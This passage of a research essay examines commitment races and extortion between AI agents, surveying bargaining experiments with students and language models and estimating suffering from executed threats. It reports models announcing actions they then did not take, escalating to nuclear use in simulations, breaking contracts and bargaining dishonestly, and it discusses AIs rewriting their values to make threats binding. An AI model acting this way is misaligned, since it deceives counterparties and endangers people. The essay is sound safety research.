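Suppose the period is an hour. The target publishes its refusal at 9:00, and the extorter publishes its threat at 9:01, before seeing the refusal. They soon discover the clash, and each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which nobody else can read until the hour is up. Only the agent that published later may make its decision depend on the other's. The extorter can therefore decide to withdraw its threat if the target keeps its refusal. The refusal becomes binding at 10:00, the threat lapses a minute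 later, and nobody loses anything. If the extorter had published first, the target would have withdrawn its refusal and paid 10.

Publishing first is therefore worth 10 units, so the agents still race, but a tie or a slow message no longer leads to disaster. The protocol needs more rules to prevent new races later on:

- If agents could end the waiting period early, they would race to do that, so its length has to be fixed.
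- An agent that seals its decision at once looks as though it doesn't intend to withdraw. Agents would race to seal first, so they may have to wait before sealing.
- An agent could show the other side its decision before the hour is up, to prove that it won't back down. To discourage this, anyone who learns a decision early gets the power to cancel the commitment.

An agent might get around the last rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted go-between to seal and submit it, since the other side would believe the announcement without having seen the decision. The later agent can also refuse to withdraw and hope that the earlier one backs down.

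Changes of values fit awkwardly into such a system because an agent would have to publish its planned change and wait, when it could instead rewrite itself in private. If the extorter has already hardened outside the system and committed to its threat, a target whose refusal isn't yet binding can still withdraw it and pay 10 instead of losing 100. If the target has hardened outside the system, the extorter can withdraw its threat and lose nothing. The delay therefore still prevents a collision when only one side has hardened, but the side that ignored the rules benefits. Unless the other users can detect and punish private commitments, each agent has a reason to make one before it joins.

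## What experiments with people and AI models show

No experiment seems to have tested an extorter that has rewritten its values to commit against a target that has done the same. In the closest experiments with people, participants can bind themselves before they divide a few euros. In the closest experiments with AI, language models threaten each other in simulated crises, haggle, or respond to written threats.

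### Students who could bind themselves

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena bargain in pairs over 12 euros. A proposer offered a responder a whole number of euros, and the responder had a minimum she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, always with a new partner.

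The experiment had three versions, with 96 students in each. In the first, nobody could commit, and the proposer made an offer without knowing the responder's minimum. In the second, the responder committed to a minimum, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the third, both players committed at the same time to a minimum share for themselves, then saw each other's commitments. Nobody could back down from a commitment, because the software imposed an impasse on any division that gave a player less than she had committed to.

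| Who could commit | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | Proposers tried to keep about 60% on average, and responders often rejected low offers |
| Responder only | 2, 10 | Responders mostly committed to half or slightly more |
| Both at once | 2, 10 | Both mostly committed to half |

The predictions assume that players care only about money. A responder who commits to 10 leaves the proposer with 2 euros whether or not they agree, so the proposer may as well agree. When both can commit, the proposer gains nothing by committing. She can wait to see what the responder demands, offer that and keep the rest. Committing herself could only cause a clash. A target is in a similar position if the extorter can't see in time that the target has hardened its values.

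The students behaved differently. Responders committed to 6.4 euros on average, and none committed to 10, although seven proposers in the first version demanded 10 or more for themselves. When both sides could commit, proposers also committed, though they had no reason to. By the last rounds, nearly all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros, and clashes had almost disappeared.

The power to commit even made agreement more likely. By the last round, the chance of a deal was 21 percentage points higher when only the responder could commit than when nobody could, and 26 points higher when both could. Responders earned over 2 euros more than they did without commitment, while proposers earned about the same, so the extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

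Reaching agreement took practice, though. When both players could commit, the chance of it rose by almost 2 percentage points with each round. Two powerful AI systems that have never met would be more like the students in their first round than in their last.

### Why they stopped at half

Pei's model of repeated bargaining also predicts that players commit to exactly half, but it does so because giving in sets a precedent between the same two players, and these students never met the same partner twice. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity, or a concern for equal opportunities, explains the results better.

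In their model of reciprocity, a proposer turns spiteful when the responder's commitment rules out an even split. At a level of spite that fits the data well, she subtracts two-thirds of a euro from her own score for every euro the responder gets. If the responder commits to 7 euros, the proposer can get only 5, so agreeing is worth 5 − (2/3 × 7), or about 0.33, to her. An impasse is worth 2, so she refuses. If the responder commits to 6, the proposer feels no spite and accepts her 6 euros.

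A proposer like this resembles a target that has committed to refusing greedy demands but not fair ones. She didn't have to rewrite her values, because they already led her to refuse greedy demands, and responders who expected this had good reason not to ask for more than half. If AI systems don't react to greedy demands this way, they may exploit commitments more fully than the students did. If they do but disagree about what is fair, they could end up like Kokotajlo's two AGIs.

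### Looking at the other side's commitment

Inspection protects a hardened target only if the extorter acts on what it finds. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, *Pre-commitment in bargaining with endogenous credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2024) tested something similar. Responders chose a minimum offer and a cost they would bear if they accepted less, and proposers saw both. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the commitment credible. But proposers could commit too, and telling responders this beforehand did not change the responders' commitments.

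Proposers therefore reacted to commitments much as a soft target would, but responders didn't react as an inspecting extorter would. This is a problem for premise 4 of the skeptical argument, that extorters won't threaten a target that is sure to refuse. It is also a reason not to assume that agents will use information just because they have it. But this is only one experiment about dividing money, and a capable AI might well be more careful.

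*Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested something closer to a visible change of values. Players in an ultimatum game sent delegates to bargain for them, and the other side could see what the delegates stood to gain. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, the side that sent a delegate benefited, whether it was the proposer or the responder. A delegate with different incentives has different goals from the person who sent it, much as a hardened agent has different goals from its earlier self. But the experiment didn't let both sides commit at the same moment, so we can't tell from it how often they would clash.

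In theory, one-sided commitment can also cause disagreement if each side has private information about its costs. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit*, tested a model that predicts this. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for people who care about more than their own payoff.

The students' success offers little reassurance about extortion. They could split the 12 euros equally, an obvious compromise that an extorter and its target lack. The students also had little to lose, since an impasse left each pair with 2 euros instead of 12 but destroyed nothing they already owned. And the software changed what they could do without changing what they wanted, so a student who regretted her commitment would gladly have taken a way out, like the extorter that has handed its button to a machine.

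### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

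After a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. If targets in the running example paid that rarely, a blind extorter would lose an average of 1.25 units per threat and should stop making threats. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

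The models looked like a population of hardened agents partly because of the game's rules. In each turn, territory shifted toward whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore gain by escalating even if its opponent never backed down, so these models had much less need to harden than the extorter in the running example.

Payne's prompts encouraged the models to be unyielding without telling them to. They described one leader as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk and a doctrine of massive retaliation, and the other as worried about looking weak. GPT-5.2's behavior also depended on whether the game had a deadline. It was restrained in the four games without one and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six. So a model that gives way in one test may not do so in another.

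The models also had no way to bind themselves to an action. They could announce one action and take another, and Gemini did so about half the time. Their clashes were therefore between players who were stubborn but not bound by any commitment.

Payne concludes that conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. The games in which models played copies of themselves don't support this very well. Two copies of Claude, which found each other credible, went nuclear by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Two copies of Gemini didn't find each other credible, yet they reached the nuclear level in the first turn. What opponents expect an agent to do seems to matter more than whether they find it credible. Opponents believed that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, and they took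 advantage of this in the games without a deadline.

The simulation also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars started this way, each after GPT-5.2 had made an already extreme choice. An agent that makes larger and larger threats can carry out the worst of them by accident, even if it never meant to.

### Haggling, training and broken promises

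Language models are much less aggressive when nothing in the game encourages them to fight. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, without telling them to be unyielding. In one game, two players each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Almost any two demands in that range are compatible. Most of the models also took very few risks.

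Training models to maximize their own gain makes them bargain harder and less honestly, according to *Used Car Salesbots* (2026). They still sound bland, but without being told to, they make offers so bad that the other side would do better to walk away. This is the closest these experiments come to hardening, but the developers make the change, not the model, and they don't make it to influence the other side.

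An agent can bargain hard without being committed. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents broke their contracts when it suited them. They did so less often when the prompt forbade it or when they had a reason to care about future dealings, but these changes often left them substantially worse off. A target threatened by such a model would have good reason to suspect a bluff. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues told agents to coerce a peer in negotiations over a meeting time, but talks that ended without a deal largely canceled out the gains from coercion.

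### Tests of surrogate goals

Of these experiments, only the work on surrogate goals by Oesterheld and colleagues tests a remedy. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user of an AI system. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements about the user's business, and a surrogate threat, such as burning $100. The aim was for the system to give in to both equally often, as with Alice's sphere. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

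By default, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, even without instructions to refuse. This would have made the test trivial, so the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied responses. Even strong models often gave in to threats of things the models didn't care about, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real threats.

Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the right responses. The other split the task into three steps. The model first decides whether it faces a surrogate threat. If it does, it translates the threat into the corresponding ordinary one. A fresh copy of the model then responds to the translation without knowing that anyone threatened to burn money, so it can't take the threat less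 seriously for that reason.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. But it didn't work well with GPT-3.5, which often refused to write out the translated threat, so the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

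This result is encouraging for the target's side of the arrangement. With the three-step method, though, no part of the system actually cares about burned money. The software around the model makes the model act as if it cared, and the owner could remove that software after an extorter had agreed to threaten the surrogate. The experiment also didn't include an extorter that could decide whether to trust the surrogate goal, and neither side had hardened.

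### How well the models' assumptions hold up

The best-supported assumption is that a visible commitment influences someone who hasn't made one. The evidence from people went against two other common assumptions, that they demand as much as their commitments can secure and that they commit only when they stand to gain. These results count against theories in which both sides try to take everything. They also weaken the skeptic's case, since some people committed when waiting would have been safer.

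The evidence on AI models is thin and mostly about models that developers have since replaced, so it may not apply to their successors. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to under 2% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% across four generations of Google's Flash models. If ordinary updates can change a model's behavior that much, an agent that has checked its counterpart's values may have to check them again after every update.

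None of these experiments let an agent change its own values, prove the change to an opponent, and face an opponent that had done the same, so the assumptions that matter most for collisions remain untested. Researchers could fairly easily run a first test by giving two language models the payoffs of the button story and letting each rewrite its own instructions before they meet. They could vary whether the models see each other's instructions first, and count how many threats are carried out. But a model can ignore its instructions, so rewriting them is only a rough substitute for changing what an agent wants.

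## From executed threats to astronomical suffering

No experiment has measured how often hardened agents would collide, so any estimate of the suffering they might cause has to rest on guesses. Splitting the estimate into parts at least makes the guesses easier to argue about. When a possible extorter meets a possible target, the expected suffering from executed threats is:

chance of a threat × chance that the target refuses it × chance that the extorter then carries it out × suffering caused

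Each chance assumes that the step before it has happened.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that before either side hardens, extorters make threats in 50% of meetings, targets refuse 10% of those threats, and extorters carry out 20% of the refused ones. Extorters then execute threats in 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1% of meetings. After both sides harden, targets refuse 90% of threats and extorters carry out 95% of the refused ones.

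| | Threat made | Threat refused | Refused threat executed | Meetings with an executed threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| After hardening, threats as common as before | 50% | 90% | 95% | 43% |
| After hardening, break-even for executed threats | 1.2% | 90% | 95% | 1% |
| After hardening, break-even for total harm if each execution is ten times worse | 0.12% | 90% | 95% | 0.1% |

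So hardening makes executed threats rarer only if the chance of a threat falls below about 1.2%, making threats about 43 times rarer. If escalation also makes each executed threat ten times worse, total harm falls only if threats become about 430 times rarer.

These break-even points depend heavily on how agents behaved before hardening. If targets already refused 30% of threats and extorters already carried out half of the refused ones, threats would only have to fall from 50% of meetings to about 9%. In the original button story, however, an extorter that cares only about money never presses the button, so executed threats start at zero and hardening can only add to them.

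The 1.2% figure also assumes that extorters threaten hardened and soft targets alike. Suppose that 90% of targets have hardened and 90% of extorters inspect. The inspecting extorters threaten only soft targets, which give in, so they make threats in 9% of all meetings and never carry one out. The remaining, blind extorters could make threats in almost 12% of their own meetings before executed threats became more common than they were before hardening. The skeptic therefore only needs threats from blind extorters to be rare.

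A blind extorter that knew how many targets had hardened would expect to lose more than 3 units per threat. A blind extorter would therefore threaten only if it had committed to making threats before learning how many targets had hardened, had misjudged that number, or wanted to make threats for their own sake.

### When an executed threat makes anyone suffer

A collision in the button story destroys $10,000 and hurts nobody, because both agents care only about money. Two agents that cared only about paperclips would threaten each other's paperclips, since neither would give up anything to prevent pain. They might waste an enormous amount of metal, and bystanders might get hurt, but neither would have a reason to pressure the other by causing suffering.

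Threatening suffering is only worthwhile if the target minds it, either because it can suffer itself or because it cares about someone who can. The extorter also has to be able to cause the suffering, which on an astronomical scale probably means creating or controlling huge numbers of digital minds. DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that whether such minds could suffer is controversial in philosophy. If they can't, an extorter could still use them against a target that thinks they can. A collision would then be a disaster by the target's values even though nobody suffered.

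If digital minds can suffer, an extorter might need only a small share of the available resources to cause astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. A billionth of that would still be more than a million times today's human population. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) warns that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they controlled only 1% of the accessible universe.

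An extorter with many possible threats will often do best by threatening suffering. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. They think threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives her more leverage, for the same sacrifice on her part, than threatening to destroy something good or to stop producing it. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

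### Compassion as a weak point

The animals are useful to Alice because Bob cares about them. Likewise, an AI that shares humans' concern about suffering would give extorters a reason to threaten suffering, whereas an AI that cared only about paperclips would not. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo concludes that if people built an AGI with good values and it got into fights with agents that had other values, they would wish they had built a paperclip maximizer. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann sees a related drawback to persuading others to share one's values, since extorters become more likely to target those values instead of someone else's, and weighs it against the protection that shared values can give.

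Compassionate agents may also be less willing to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the correct moral view could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

An indifferent AI wouldn't necessarily be safer. DiGiovanni describes futures in which agents cause vast suffering as a side effect, for example by forcing digital minds to do the work of an interstellar civilization, and compares this to slavery, where much of the suffering came from slaveholders' lack of moral concern for the people they exploited. An indifferent AI would lack a compassionate AI's reason to avoid causing such suffering. Making one AI indifferent also does little good if people or other AIs still care, since an extorter can threaten them instead.

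So compassion gives extorters a reason to cause suffering on purpose, but it also protects against suffering that agents cause through neglect. It isn't clear which effect is larger. This is one reason to doubt that giving AI human values is enough to prevent s-risks. DiGiovanni adds others, such as the possibility that cruel people would control an obedient AI.

### Why people disagree about the size of the risk

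Skeptics expect the chance of a threat to fall close to zero, because an extorter that checks first gains nothing by threatening a target that is sure to refuse. They can also argue that a superintelligence has every incentive to bargain well and won't need people to teach it how. If the chance is that low, the other numbers hardly matter.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk accept part of this. They expect AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but don't consider this overwhelmingly likely. In their April 2026 agenda, they doubt that ordinary progress in AI will carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. They also warn that AIs might adopt the improvements only after a conflict has broken out. In one of their examples, which resembles Schelling's crossing letters, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify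 what the other has done.

DiGiovanni explains how such a conflict could cause suffering even though none of the AIs wants it. AIs that can't reach a compromise may do harm as a tactic, and every side will regret the result. The causes of war between rational people should apply to AIs too, insofar as game theory describes how they behave. But this is only an argument that the danger is possible, and the Center's researchers don't always try to show more. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* openly assumes, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to be worth thinking about. The Center expects people to disagree mainly about how likely and how large various conflicts would be.

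Kokotajlo is less settled, describing the claims in *The Commitment Races problem* as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. Yet in September 2020 he added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to think about. He wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter even more than giving AI the right values. In acausal trade, agents that never communicate bargain by reasoning about each other, so an AI might face extorters it could never meet. Kokotajlo would be especially worried if such trade is real.

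Threats have also begun to appear in work that is mostly hopeful about the long-term future. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organization Forethought, MacAskill (2025) asks how to make good futures even better instead of how to avoid catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill, whose essay is part of the series, base much of their hope on trade between groups with different values, but threats could make the same bargaining harmful. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats might be quite hard to prevent and could leave the future "worse than nothing".

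Law may not be enough to stop these threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that existing laws against blackmail and extortion still leave room for threats that destroy value, perhaps because the line is hard to draw objectively. They aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. They think prevention is worth considerable effort, even if it requires sacrifices, because most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to executed threats. They say they haven't studied the subject in depth. Public writing on it is scarce, partly because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely.

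### Extorters who are already hard

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is more pessimistic, for reasons that don't depend on AIs rewriting their values. Fanatics often refuse any compromise over things they hold sacred, like a target with an infinite penalty for giving in. They also accept few moral limits on what they do to enemies, so others believe their threats. An AI that faithfully served such people could be as unyielding as one that had rewritten its values to commit itself.

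According to the same essay, fanatics' promises are less believable than their threats because their enemies know that the fanatics think they deserve punishment. This matters for extortion because every demand includes a promise not to harm the target if it pays. In the running example, a target that is certain to suffer if it refuses will pay 10 units unless it thinks there is more than a 90% chance that the extorter will harm it anyway. If the demand is 50 units, a 50% chance is enough for it to refuse. Distrust therefore makes targets more likely to refuse, especially when demands are large, and these extorters are also unusually likely to carry out their threats.

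Some fanatics want their enemies to suffer whatever those enemies do. They are dangerous, but as with any extorter who likes harm in general, their targets have no reason to give in. Part of the suffering the essay warns about would come from punishment or cruelty, and changing how targets respond to threats would not prevent it.

### Published estimates

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the probability that executed threats will cause astronomical suffering, only a few broad comparisons and some figures for related questions.

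Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks are about as probable and as severe as risks of human extinction. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different outcomes. Sotala and Gloor include any future with so many people that, even if most are happy, the suffering of a small fraction outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. Neither comparison includes a number or separates s-risks caused by threats from those with other causes.

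According to the fanaticism essay, it is plausible that most expected future harm will come from intentionally caused suffering, which includes sadism and revenge as well as threats. The essay also cites a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, which gives a 74% chance that transformative AI will be multipolar, with several powerful actors instead of one. Extortion between AIs probably requires such a world. But the forecast covers only this precondition, and accounting for it lowers an estimate that assumes a multipolar world by only about a quarter.

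The same essay reports a survey about extreme punishment. Of 3,082 adults in six countries, 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. One statement was that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11% and 14% of those included in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed and gave consistent answers to two related questions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The essay warns that answers to abstract questions like these are unreliable, that the online samples were not representative and that many participants contradicted themselves. The survey is some evidence that more than a handful of people want extreme punishment, but it doesn't estimate how often people or AIs would make threats.

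Silence about bad futures isn't evidence that they are unlikely, either. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse says the series sets aside negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't think such futures are very unlikely in absolute terms.

### Rare events and expected suffering

Even a small chance that threats are executed might make them a serious concern. Suppose that each meeting carries a 1% chance of an executed threat that causes 1 unit of suffering, and a one-in-a-million chance of one that causes a billion units. The smaller threats add 0.01 units to the expected suffering and the larger ones add 1,000, so nearly all of it comes from the one-in-a-million case.

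Moral views that give more weight to harm strengthen this effect. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that 1% of all resources go into carrying out the worst possible threats. If harms and benefits count equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, because 99 − 1 = 98. If harms count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing. The arithmetic is the same for a 1% chance that all resources go into executed threats. Harms might deserve that much weight because suffering matters more than happiness, or because terrible things take fewer resources to produce than equally good ones.

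Factory farming offers some precedent for suffering being concentrated in this way. It killed about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, and DiGiovanni suggests that its rise plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. But DiGiovanni also mentions two reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. Nobody has observed one, and most agents have better uses for their resources than creating suffering.

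A critic can reply that nobody can defend the numbers. If the chance of the enormous threat is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, it adds only 0.001 units, a tenth as much as the smaller threats. No available evidence could distinguish these probabilities, yet the conclusion depends on which is right. The other parts of the estimate are almost as uncertain. If the chance of a threat could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and the chances of refusal and execution could be anywhere between their values before and after hardening, then executed threats occur in between 0.002% and 43% of meetings.

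Some of the Center's own researchers have developed this kind of doubt. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue that it is hard to assign non-arbitrary probabilities to far-future effects, so people who judge actions by all their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which action is best. They propose setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They think this approach favors work with nearer-term benefits.

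One response is to look for events in the near future that could lock the world into a lasting state. DiGiovanni points out that someone who wants to influence which state the world enters doesn't have to predict everything that happens afterward. Hardening could cause this kind of lock-in, since an AI that wants to keep its new values may keep them for a very long time. But one would still have to know which lasting state is more dangerous.

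Comparing two policies also requires fewer numbers than estimating the total risk. If hardening doesn't change how much suffering an executed threat causes, that amount cancels out of the comparison. We can then ask whether hardening makes executed threats more common without knowing whether each one would hurt a thousand beings or a trillion.

Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain, because hardening more targets can make executed threats more common if the population stays below its tipping point. Before training its systems to refuse every threat, a developer would need some idea of how many other targets will refuse and how many extorters will check.
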